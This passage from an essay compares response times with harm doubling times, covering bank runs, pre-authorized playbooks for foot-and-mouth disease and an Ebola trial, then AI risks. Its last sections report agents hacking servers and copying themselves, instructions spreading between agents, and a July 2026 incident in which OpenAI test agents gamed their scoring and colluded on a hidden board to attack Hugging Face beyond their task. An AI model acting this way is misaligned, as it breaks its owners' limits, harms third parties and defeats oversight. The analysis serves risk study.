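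Signature Bank, which also failed that spring, lost 20 percent of its deposits on 10 March. It got its extension and an emergency loan, but withdrawal requests kept coming in over the weekend. By Sunday afternoon it had $3 billion to meet $7.9 billion of outstanding requests, and regulators closed it. The Federal Reserve had also refused to accept some of its loans as collateral, so its failure is imperfect evidence of what fast lending can do.

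First Republic is a better comparison. The bank, whose customers were mostly wealthy people and businesses, lost more than $100 billion in deposits in the first quarter of 2023. It borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window and $13.8 billion from a new Federal Reserve program, and eleven large banks deposited another $30 billion. This money kept it open until 1 May, when regulators seized it and sold it to JPMorgan. But the bank was paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its older assets, which was pushing it towards insolvency. SVB would probably have had the same problem because its bonds had low yields.

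Those seven weeks still gave the authorities time to arrange a sale, whereas SVB's collapse gave them only a weekend to contain the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window* explains that the duty to deal with failing banks at the lowest cost usually means closing them as soon as possible, but that emergency loans may reduce the cost if they allow a more orderly end. At SVB and Signature, the government had to guarantee the uninsured deposits.

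### The 2026 proposals

Two proposals from 2026 would move the slow steps to before a run starts. In one of them, *A Reset on Liquidity Regulation*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in March to reward banks for pre-positioning, which means pledging collateral to the discount window in advance. Regulators require large banks to hold cash and other assets that they can sell quickly. Under the proposal, a bank could meet part of this requirement, up to a cap, with the amount it can borrow against pre-positioned collateral. Regulators might set each bank's cap based on how much it has actually borrowed from the window, to give banks a reason to use it regularly. They might also raise the cap during a crisis.

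The other is a bill, the Discount Window Preparedness Act. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *Bill Summary* (2026), it would require banks with more than $100 billion in assets to take out a test loan every quarter, and those with $10 billion to $100 billion to do so twice a year. Regulators would have to give banks credit for successful tests and collateral pledged in advance. The Federal Reserve would have to keep the window open until 8 p.m., offer loans through an online platform, and agree with the FHLBs on simpler procedures for moving collateral.

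These measures match the obstacles of 9 March fairly closely. Regular test loans would have shown SVB's managers that the bank was not ready, and the test transfer would already have been done. Simpler procedures might have freed the collateral at the FHLB. Longer hours would have helped less, because SVB missed a 7 p.m. deadline in New York. Moving it to 8 p.m. would have added one hour, and only if the Federal Reserve also accepted collateral that late. Scott and Kortje go further and recommend instant transfers of collateral.

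The main objection is that banks would use the credit to hold fewer safe assets, which is what Bessent wants so that they can lend more. These assets now make up 25 percent of large banks' balance sheets, up from roughly 10 percent before the 2008 crisis. If a bank pledges $10 billion of loans and then holds $10 billion less in cash, it can borrow sooner but has no more money to meet a run. SVB paid out $41 billion of its own cash on 9 March before it ran short. A bank with less cash would have needed to borrow from the Federal Reserve hours earlier, perhaps before anyone there knew about the run.

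*Can US banks have it all?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, adds that banks might pledge their riskier assets and use the safe ones elsewhere, which would leave them relying on the assets that are hardest to sell in a crisis. The European Central Bank accepts a wide range of collateral without much trouble, but it does so because some of its member countries have small government bond markets. Bruegel is more worried that US regulators also plan to lower capital requirements, which would loosen the limits on banks' risk-taking just as they get easier access to emergency money.

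Banks also avoid the discount window because borrowing there makes them look weak. The Richmond Fed quotes William Demchak, chief executive of the large US bank PNC, as saying of the window that "the day you hit it" for anything but a test, "you effectively have told the world you failed." The Federal Reserve names borrowers only after two years, but it publishes lending by each regional branch every week, and traders can often guess which bank is behind a jump. Bessent expects regular use to reduce the stigma, but Bruegel thinks it could get worse for a bank that has to ask for more than its pre-positioned collateral allows. Test loans would not help much, because everyone knows they are tests. A bank that fears the signal may still put off a real request until its customers are already leaving, losing hours before any of the steps that the proposals speed up.

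## What pre-authorized playbooks shorten, and what they cost

In Hawaii and at Silicon Valley Bank, people lost much of their time to questions that somebody could have settled months earlier, such as who may retract an alert or how to move collateral. Institutions can settle such questions with a pre-authorized playbook, a written plan that lets a named person take a stated action without further approval once a stated trigger is met.

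### The parts of a playbook

Suppose the invented market town writes a playbook after its outbreak. If the hospital reports three linked cases of unexplained pneumonia within a week, the health officer on duty may close the market for up to five days. The town has already printed the notices and hired guards, who have practiced the closure. The market reopens early if a laboratory finds a harmless cause. Otherwise it reopens after five days, unless the council votes to keep it shut. Within a month the council reviews what the officer did and whether three cases was the right threshold.

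The three cases are the trigger, the officer is the named decision-maker, and closing the market is the permitted action. The notices and the guards are the pre-positioned means. The five-day limit is the expiry, the laboratory result provides a way to reverse the closure early, and the council carries out the review.

A tired officer should be able to check the trigger at two in the morning. If the playbook allowed closure for "a serious threat to public health", the officer would first have to decide whether the threat was serious, and deliberation would start again.

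Many prepared plans lack some of these parts. Chatham House, a London think tank, gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to another group of gases. A full draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree to it. The draft shortened deliberation once they were willing, but it gave nobody the power to act without their agreement.

### Which delays get shorter

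Suppose a harm spreads for ten days before a countermeasure takes effect: three days of detection, three of deliberation, two of authorization and two of execution. With a playbook, detection still takes three days, but officials have already deliberated. Authorization shrinks to checking the trigger, which might take six hours. Execution falls to 18 hours, but only if the equipment is in place and people have practiced using it.

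| | No playbook | Playbook, but no means in place | Playbook, means in place and rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Deliberation | 3 days | None | None |
| Authorization | 2 days | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Execution | 2 days | 2 days | 18 hours |
| Total | 10 days | 5.25 days | 4 days |
| Growth if T = 3 days | 10.1 times | 3.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Doublings if T = 1 hour | 240 | 126 | 96 |

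If the harm doubles every three days, the rehearsed playbook prevents two doublings and leaves the harm a quarter as large as it would otherwise be. Detection takes three of the remaining four days, so any further large gain has to come from detecting the harm sooner.

If the harm doubles every hour, the playbook makes no practical difference. A single case would pass the number of people on Earth after 33 doublings, and the harm has time to double 72 times before anyone notices it. Even if an alarm detected it at once, it could double 24 times during the one-day response.

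People can respond much faster than that when the person with the power to act is on duty and has the switch at hand. If checking the trigger and acting take ten minutes, a harm that doubles every hour grows by only 12 percent in the meantime. But even when containment capacity is a thousand times the harm's size at detection, a ten-minute response is fast enough only if the harm takes at least a minute to double. In ten minutes, Slammer would have had time to double 70 times. Against a harm that fast, the only option is for a machine to act automatically as soon as it detects the trigger, though people can still choose the trigger and the action beforehand.

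### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. Governments ban the movement of livestock and kill infected herds to stop an outbreak. Britain had no national movement ban ready when the disease arrived in 2001, but it had one ready in 2007.

On 19 February 2001, a vet at an abattoir in Essex reported sick pigs. A laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth disease the next afternoon. The national ban took effect at 5 p.m. on 23 February, about three days after the confirmation.

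The disease had already reached at least 57 farms in 16 counties before anyone confirmed the first case. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (Anderson, 2002), the report of an official inquiry, traced it to pigs on a farm in northeast England that probably caught it around 7 February. The virus then reached sheep on a nearby farm, probably on the wind, and on 13 February the farmer sent 16 of them to market. A dealer took some on to a larger market at Longtown in Cumbria, where about 25,000 sheep may have been exposed by the time of the ban.

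The veterinary service had planned for ten infected farms at once, following European guidelines. In the formula for available time, the harm at detection, D, was already larger than the containment capacity, C, so even an immediate response could not have kept the outbreak within the plan. The government eventually raised C by appointing more than 2,500 temporary vets and bringing in the army.

Speed still mattered a great deal. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh University, told a parliamentary committee that if the ban had come on 20 February, the epidemic would have been between a third and a half of its actual size. That would have meant roughly 700 to 1,000 infected premises instead of 2,026. *Parallels, differences and lessons* (Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports this estimate as a reduction *by* a third to a half, which is a smaller effect. But according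 to Woolhouse's statement, as Anderson quotes it, the three-day delay doubled or tripled the epidemic, which is about how much a harm would grow in that time if it doubled every two to three days.

The government also gave advance notice of the ban. The minister agreed to the order on the morning of 23 February, and animals already on the road at 5 p.m. could finish their journeys. Several people told the inquiry that more animals moved that evening than ever before. Government epidemiologists estimated that 19 more farms caught the disease in the seven hours between the signing of the order and the start of the ban.

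Anderson thought officials could have justified a ban three days earlier. By the evening of 20 February they knew that the pigs must have caught the virus somewhere, so at least one undiscovered farm was still spreading it. Even a year later, the veterinary service disagreed, believing that a national ban so early would have lacked both justification and support. Anderson had some sympathy with this but concluded that the ban should have been ready. If the two sides had argued about it in 2000, the argument would not have given the virus three more days to spread.

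The Netherlands restricted the movement of animals imported from Britain on 21 February, one day after the British confirmation, and began limiting its own sheep trade. It still had its first case a month later. The likely source was a group of calves from Ireland that had been in contact with infected British sheep at a rest stop in France, a route the restrictions on British imports did not cover.

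Delays in carrying out the cull also enlarged the British epidemic. A University of Warwick model predicts that the impact would have been a quarter as large if vets had killed infected herds quickly from the start and begun killing animals on neighboring farms earlier.

### The same disease in 2007

After 2001 the government wrote a detailed contingency plan and revised it every year. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reviewed how the plan worked when the disease returned.

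| | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable first infection | 7 February | 26 July |
| First report to government vets | 19 February | 2 August |
| Laboratory confirmation | 20 February | 3 August |
| National movement ban | 23 February | 3 August |
| First meeting of the government's crisis committee | After 31 days | About 3 hours after confirmation |
| Infected premises in the end | 2,026 | 8 |

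The plan cut the authorization delay from three days to a few hours, but this was only one of many reasons the second outbreak was so much smaller. The first farmer to notice sick cattle called the authorities about a week after the probable infection, compared with twelve days in 2001. The virus had leaked from a laboratory site a few kilometers away, so scientists could identify the strain and its likely source within 48 hours. The area had few livestock. New rules also required farmers who brought in animals to wait before moving others out (six days in England and Wales), which made it harder for the disease to spread from market to market as it had in 2001.

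Anderson credited the immediate ban with helping to contain the disease, which seems fair. But with so few animals nearby, a three-day delay might have done much less damage in 2007 than in 2001. The total of eight infected premises is therefore weak evidence of how many infections a playbook prevents. As Anderson noted, it is also weak evidence of how the plan would perform in a large epidemic, because the plan never had to work in several regions at once.

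The plan left some decisions open, including whether to vaccinate. Officials had a decision tree and a contractor, who had 50 teams and about 300,000 doses ready within six days of confirmation. The minister then decided not to vaccinate. The preparation had removed most of the delay in carrying out a decision to vaccinate, while leaving the choice to a person. That makes sense for a measure whose value depends on how the outbreak develops.

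### A vaccine trial ready in four days

Pre-authorized playbooks can also speed up research during an outbreak. On 30 January 2025, Uganda confirmed an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Sudan species of the virus, which had no licensed vaccine. Four days later, doctors in Kampala began a trial of a candidate vaccine. WHO described this as an unprecedented speed for a randomized vaccine trial in an emergency (*Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda*, 2025).

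Most of the preparation dated from 2022, when an earlier outbreak of the same virus ended before a trial could start. Researchers had written the protocol, the health ministry had named the lead investigators, and the teams had trained. Gupta (2025) reports in *What it takes to launch a world-first vaccination trial during an outbreak* that the contracts and ethics clearance were also in place, and that 2,000 vials of vaccine had been in the country since 2022. Gupta works for IAVI, the nonprofit that supplied the vaccine. In the four days that remained, staff took refresher courses, checked that the doses had stayed cold enough, and identified the first groups of contacts to vaccinate.

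The preparations could not speed up detection. Global Health Now's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*, by a manager at the organization that developed the target, reports that detection took ten days and starting the response took one. The first confirmed patient, a health worker, had died before the trial began.

The trial eventually vaccinated more than 130 people in 17 groups of contacts. Uganda declared the outbreak over on 26 April, after 14 infections. Gupta was still waiting for the results in August, so the quick start is evidence only about preparation. With so few cases, the trial may not show whether the vaccine protects people. But a trial that took months to arrange would have started after the outbreak ended, as happened in 2022.

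### How playbooks fail

A playbook helps little if it was written for a different threat. Sumption and colleagues suggest that British planners expected COVID-19 to behave like influenza, for which vaccines and antiviral drugs exist. COVID-19 had neither at first, and contact tracing mattered much more. A playbook's trigger can fail in the same way. In the Congolese outbreak of 2026, a plan that required a positive test for the Zaire species of Ebola would not have been activated, because a different species was causing the deaths. A trigger based on effects, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths, would have worked for either species, but it would also produce more false alarms.

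Other failures come from steps that nobody has tried. In 2001 the first samples reached the laboratory in the evening and waited there overnight, because nobody had read the email announcing them. The 2007 plan also had gaps:

- Only one trained regional director was available on the first day, with one day's training, and could stay only for the weekend.
- The company that burned the carcasses had no contract with the government beforehand and had taken part in no exercise.
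- Officials had to write licenses for low-risk movements, such as taking animals to slaughter, from scratch.
- In England, farmers could not bury dead animals on the farm, and the movement ban stopped them from sending the carcasses away.

Most of the exercises had practiced the first few decisions, and all of these steps come later. An official told Anderson that he knew of no exercise that had reached carcass disposal. The same weakness has appeared in planning for disruptions to the food supply. Food companies had little part in writing or rehearsing the government's playbook, according to the National Audit Office's *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry*.

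People may also hesitate to use a playbook that works. The vet who examined the first sick cattle in 2007 was inexperienced and knew how serious a false alarm would be, so she was unsure whether to send samples to the laboratory. A senior colleague in London insisted on it. Under the plan, a confirmed case would trigger the national ban almost automatically, so the decision to test had greater consequences. Senior officials can also cause delay by adding their own checks. In 2001 three vets at the abattoir were certain by noon on the first day that the pigs had one of two dangerous diseases. The ministry waited for a positive test, asked for a second, and then had the head of the laboratory inspect the pigs. The killing began about 30 hours after the vets had reached their conclusion.

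One remedy is to use false alarms as rehearsals. Anderson's first inquiry suggested sending a "flying squad" of vets to suspected cases, most of which turn out to be something else. This works for a farm visit, but a needless national ban costs far more, and farmers who have obeyed several may ignore the next. Bans can draw objections even when the outbreak is real. The Scottish Government's *FMD Review (Scotland) 2007* reports that many people in Scotland thought the effects of the ban disproportionate, since the disease was some 500 kilometers from the border.

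People also adapt to a rule once they know it. *Impact of regulatory perturbations to disease spread through cattle movements* simulated epidemics under British movement rules and found that the rules reduced spread, but that the effect faded over time. Farmers earn money by moving cattle, so they find new patterns of trade that the rules hinder less. An adversary has a stronger reason to adapt. If an attacker knows that a company will disconnect its network when ten machines are infected, the attacker can stop at nine while looking for something to steal, or infect ten to force a shutdown. Keeping the trigger secret helps, but it also hides it from people who might point out that it is wrong.

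### Reversible actions and lower triggers

An action that officials can quickly undo should have a lower trigger, because the less harm a needless response does, the less likely the threat has to be to justify acting. On the evening of 3 August 2007, for example, Northern Ireland's government banned the movement of animals, although it had no known case. More than 40 vets traced every animal imported from Great Britain since 1 July and found no signs of disease. The government lifted the ban after 41 hours. A needless ban of that length delays some sales and journeys to slaughter, but most can go ahead two days later.

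Slaughtering a herd is irreversible, but in 2001 vets often ordered it without waiting for a laboratory result, because waiting would have let the disease spread. They took samples from 85 percent of the outbreak premises, and Sumption and colleagues report that later analysis could not confirm infection in 23 percent of those where animals had been slaughtered. Many of these herds were probably healthy, though some may still have had the virus. Killing them quickly may have been right on the evidence at the time.

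A playbook can set several triggers for the same threat. In 2007 a suspected case was enough for a one-kilometer restriction zone around the farm, while the national ban required laboratory confirmation. If suspicion had also been enough for the national ban, and vets had investigated 50 suspected cases a year with a day of testing for each, farmers could have lost up to 50 days of trade.

An action that is easy to reverse in law may still be hard to reverse in practice. In 2001 the government let local councils close all the footpaths in their areas to keep walkers from spreading the virus. On 16 March it withdrew the power to impose new blanket closures, but the existing ones stayed in force. Ministers considered ending them but held back because local elections were approaching and they expected farmers and councilors to object. The remaining closures lasted until July, and tourism suffered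 the largest financial losses of the epidemic. If the original order had set a two-week limit, the closures would have ended unless their supporters won an extension.

An expiry date can also come too soon. In 2007 European rules allowed the restrictions around the infected farms to end 30 days after the last farm was cleaned, if tests were negative. The government lifted them on 8 September, the first possible day, and declared the outbreak over. Three days later a farmer outside the old zone reported sick animals. The virus had spread unnoticed from the second infected farm, and the government had to reimpose the national ban. Farmers had supported the first ban, but Anderson found them impatient and ready to challenge the second.

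The date should therefore prompt a new decision based on current evidence, and officials can often relax a measure in stages. In *Quantifying the Risk of Localised Animal Movement Bans for Foot-and-Mouth Disease*, Schley, Gubbins and Paton (2009) studied how soon a government could replace a national movement ban with zones around known outbreaks. They concluded that the change was practical if epidemiologists could estimate how many other farms each known infected farm was infecting. That estimate requires good tracing data, which Britain lacked in 2007.

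### Who answers for a decision made in advance

The most serious objection to playbooks is that they weaken accountability. When a minister bans the movement of livestock, farmers know whom to blame, and parliament can demand an explanation. Under a playbook, the official who gives the order can reply that the trigger was met. The people who chose the trigger may have left office years ago, and they could not have known the circumstances in which others would use it. The people it harms may never have had a say. In 2001, farmers whose herds escaped slaughter but who could not move their animals received no compensation.

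Defenders of playbooks answer that the power can be narrow, short and open to later review. Chatham House recommends this combination for AI crises, proposing emergency powers that take effect automatically on a defined trigger but remain subject to scrutiny, limits set by courts, and strict transparency. A narrow power limits what an official can do wrong. When the power expires, the decision returns to elected representatives while the measure still matters, and a review lets those who were harmed question both the official who carried out the plan and the people who wrote it.

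The British record mostly supports this answer, because ministers improvised emergency powers in 2001 with little accountability. They rushed out the first order on footpaths on 27 February, found that it did not give councils the intended powers, and replaced it on 2 March. They changed the policy on killing healthy animals at short notice and often explained it poorly. There had been little public debate beforehand, so people argued about these measures while the disease was spreading. The plan used in 2007 had gone through an open consultation every year, so farmers who disliked the national ban had been able to object before it was needed.

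But reviews help only if somebody acts on them. Anderson criticized the ministry's information systems in 2002 and found them little changed in 2008. The National Audit Office's *Resilience to animal diseases* (2025) reports that the ministry itself rated the risk of being unable to respond effectively to an outbreak at 20 out of 25. The auditors also found significant gaps in the contingency plans, according to Farmers Weekly's *UK found ‘unprepared’ for severe animal disease outbreak*.

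The authorization could also expire, for example every three years, unless the current minister has seen the plan rehearsed and signs it again. Someone in office would then always be answerable for the trigger. But if a minister forgets or refuses to sign, the next outbreak could arrive when nobody has the power to act.

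## How fast AI harms can double

Some harms from AI systems could spread slowly enough for people to respond with a rehearsed plan, while others could spread so fast that only a machine could respond in time. These harms can spread by at least four routes, each with its own maximum speed.

| What spreads | What sets the speed |
|---|---|
| New copies of an AI system | Hardware, money, and the time needed to transfer and start a copy |
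| An instruction or behavior, among AI agents that are already running | How often agents read one another's messages, and how many act on them |
| An attack or image made with AI, through ordinary networks | The network and the people who use it |
| A fault that all copies of a system share | Nothing has to spread, so there is no doubling time |

An agent is an AI model that can run programs, change files and send messages without a person approving each step.

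### New copies of a system

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy on a computer with suitable graphics processors (GPUs). Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security lab, tested whether agents could break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

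Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In the longest test, the researchers gave one prompt to an agent in Canada that ran Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download. The agent copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

A chain like this adds one copy per hop. The number doubles only if every copy goes on making more. If an attempt takes a time τ and succeeds with probability q, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + q in that time, so the doubling time is

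T = τ × ln 2 / ln(1 + q)

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. At 54 minutes per attempt, that gives a doubling time of 2.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in 81 percent, which gives a doubling time of 63 minutes. Opus has no access to its own weights, so it copied a Qwen model instead. Its result measures skill at breaking in and installing software, and is weak evidence of whether Opus itself could escape.

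Palisade also built a simulator that links such replications together. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this simulator, which is a doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call its result an upper limit.

Copying would probably be much slower outside the laboratory. Each test server had one easily exploited weakness and no other defenses, and the prompt told the agent which server to attack. A real agent would have to find servers that are reachable, badly protected and equipped with enough GPUs. Air and colleagues think this search is the main bottleneck. If there were only 1,000 such servers, copies that doubled every 53 minutes would fill them in about nine hours, and the copying would then stop.

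Transfer time matters too. The largest model in the tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

AI models have quickly become better at copying themselves. In 2025, *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that measure parts of this ability, found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In Palisade's tests, the success rate rose from 6 percent for Anthropic's May 2025 model to 81 percent for its February 2026 model. Britain's AI Security Institute, cited by Air and colleagues, had seen no model attempt this without instructions in its evaluations. O'Reilly, an expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of nobody who had made a language model spread by copying itself outside a laboratory.

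An agent could also rent its hardware instead of stealing it. Its growth would then depend on money:

r = (income − running cost) / cost of starting another copy

Suppose a copy rents one GPU for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, which is within the range that Air and colleagues give for the smaller models. If the copy earns $60 a day, it has $24 left over. If starting another copy costs $240 in deposits, failed attempts and idle hours, then r is 0.1 a day and the copies double every 6.9 days. If income falls to $48 a day, the doubling time rises to 13.9 days, and at $36 a day growth stops.

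The income is invented, since Palisade's agents did not have to earn anything. But the example shows why the 54 minutes can be misleading. When copies have to earn enough to cover their own costs, transfer time hardly matters. They would also compete for the same work and the same GPUs, so each copy's income would tend to fall as they multiplied.

### Instructions that pass between agents

An instruction needs no new hardware, because the agents that receive it are already running. While few agents have adopted it, its growth rate is

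r = (contacts per hour × share of contacts that adopt it) − share of affected agents that drop it per hour

In an illustrative case, each affected agent reaches four others an hour, one in ten of those adopts the instruction, and owners clean up affected agents at a rate of 10 percent an hour. Then r is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 an hour, and the number of affected agents doubles every 2.3 hours. If agents checked their messages an eighth as often, r would be 0.05 − 0.1, or −0.05 an hour, so the instruction would die out.

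Contact rates vary that much in practice. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes agents that check it every 30 minutes by default, while *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) gives an interval of about four hours. Whoever sets this interval is, in effect, setting the doubling time of anything harmful that spreads there.

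A large share of agents can adopt a harmful instruction even if agents rarely misbehave on their own. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested agents in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents did something harmful in 0 to 5 percent of cases. The researchers then gave them the record of a task in which an agent was already pursuing a forbidden plan, and told them to continue. The agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, more often than when the researchers asked for it directly.

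A rare deviation could therefore spread to many agents. If an agent invents a harmful shortcut in one run out of 10,000, a company that launches 20,000 runs should expect two such shortcuts, and other agents may only need to read about them to copy them. However, Wu and colleagues planted the records themselves and did not observe a plan spreading from agent to agent.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked a planted instruction through whole chains of AI assistants in a simulation. Each simulated person had a separate assistant, and the assistants could not contact one another, so the instruction could spread only through documents that people exchanged. In the larger simulations, it still reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hops. The simulation counts steps instead of hours, so it gives no doubling time. In a real office, the instruction could spread only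 as fast as people wrote and opened documents.

*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a faster case, with 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. Attacks on other agents succeeded 40 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model. At the highest rate, the attack would affect nearly all the agents within seven or eight cycles. That is about four hours if a cycle lasts 30 minutes, or more than a day if it lasts four hours.

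Cleaning up half of the affected agents every cycle would not stop the spread, because even at the lowest success rate each one affects two more in that time. The success rates come from experiments, but the spread is only calculated. Real agents may also warn one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to get replies that enforced norms. The study counted replies, so it cannot show whether fewer agents followed the instructions.

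### Attacks and images on ordinary networks

The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte message. The largest model in Palisade's tests is about 300 million times as big, which is one reason each copy takes most of an hour, while the number of Slammer infections doubled in seconds. A worm written with AI does not have to carry the model, so it can spread as fast as any other worm. AI can shorten the time it takes to find a weakness and write the attack, but how fast the worm then spreads depends on the network.

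In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. An ordinary script did the copying, so AI does not explain how fast it spread. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said they worried less about runaway AI than about criminals who use agents to automate known methods. Such criminals could launch more attacks at once, which would increase the harm at detection, D, even if T stayed the same.

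The spread of AI-generated images also depends on people. In early January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. Making such an image had once taken some skill, and AI made it quick and easy. But someone still had to request each one, so the number grew as people saw the images and copied the idea. Rapid growth in the number of AI agents can also reflect human behavior. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of opening, but the agents joined because their owners had installed an add-on.

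### Faults that strike every copy at once

Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. A company may also change all the copies in a single update. Nearly all of them can therefore start failing at once, with no early stage when the harm is small. The formula for available time works only when there is such a stage, so it is not useful here.

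In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This is the clearest example of a harm with no early stage, although it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. A company can create an early stage by sending an update to 1 percent of machines and waiting a day before sending it to the rest.

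A shared restriction can also disable many defenders at once. When staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, they first tried leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. Anyone else who relied on the same commercial models might have been blocked at the same time.

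### The July 2026 incident: how participation grew

Agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing carried out the break-in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did.

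Before the attack, many agents faced the same fault in their test. Its designers had accidentally included programs that were impossible to exploit in the required way, and these made up some 30 to 40 percent of the total. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they expected to find information there about how the scoring worked.

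The table shows how many agents took part, with doubling times calculated from METR's counts. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Agents | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | 1 posts the first message | – |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 have posted | 31 minutes |
| 9 July, 05:00 | 76 have posted | 5.8 hours |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | About 700 are in the attack | 18 hours |
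| End of 13 July | About 1,200 have used the board | 3 days |

The rows count slightly different things, so the later doubling times are rough. The starting time is also uncertain, because OpenAI's technical report dates the first entry on the board to 16:01, seven hours before METR's first message. That entry was probably a test by the agent that later asked the others for help.

A doubling time of 31 minutes is an average and does not prove that growth was exponential. 52 agents joined in the first three hours and only 23 in the next three. Many agents were already searching in the same place, so each could have found the board independently. Wu and colleagues also note that agents could have converged on the board through a hidden channel, common inputs or separate discovery, and that the convergence alone is not enough to tell which.

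The 18-hour doubling time also reflects more than contagion, because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. With more agents to find the board, participation would have risen even if they had no influence on one another. If 300 of the 700 came from the new batches, the count without them would be 400, which implies a doubling time of 25 hours.

The spread of the attack among agents already on the board is better evidence of contagion. Early on 11 July, one agent obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. If that took ten hours, the logistic curve gives a growth rate of 0.36 an hour, or an initial doubling time of about two hours. METR found that agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined because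 they thought it would help the group.

### The July 2026 incident: how people responded

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an earlier message board, but on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt system comes online without the old messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
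| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the new board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first commands on those servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
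| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that all workloads with this family of models are shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the main model involved |

Hugging Face responded first. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions by the agents, the last at 14:14 on 13 July, almost two and a half days after the first data left the company's servers.

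Hugging Face's automated detection, which uses language models to sort security signals, had flagged the intrusion, but most of the attack happened over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that nobody read this one right away.

Chance probably limited the damage more than Hugging Face's response did. Many of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

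OpenAI's detection delay was much longer, at ten and a half days from the first message on the board to the alert of 19 July. Even that alert came from new activity inside OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

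After the alert, responders took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests, almost exactly as long as the 5 hours 26 minutes between opening the incident on 5 July and bringing the rebuilt system online. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, reported the workloads shut down by the 23rd, and on the 29th found and shut down one more version from the same family of models. The response took five and a half hours if measured to the start of stopping the tests, or ten days if measured to the last shutdown.

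Despite the fast start, people had enough time to act. The agents obtained their first data from Hugging Face almost 54 hours after the first message. If OpenAI had noticed the board before 23:00 on 10 July and reacted as quickly as it did on the 19th, responders would have begun stopping the agents before any data left Hugging Face.

Some OpenAI staff had seen the problem earlier. An internal team observed agents using a message board in late May, and responders saw one again on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant this was. If detection is dated to 27 June, the tests stopped permanently 22 days later, and most of that delay followed a decision by people who had the evidence.

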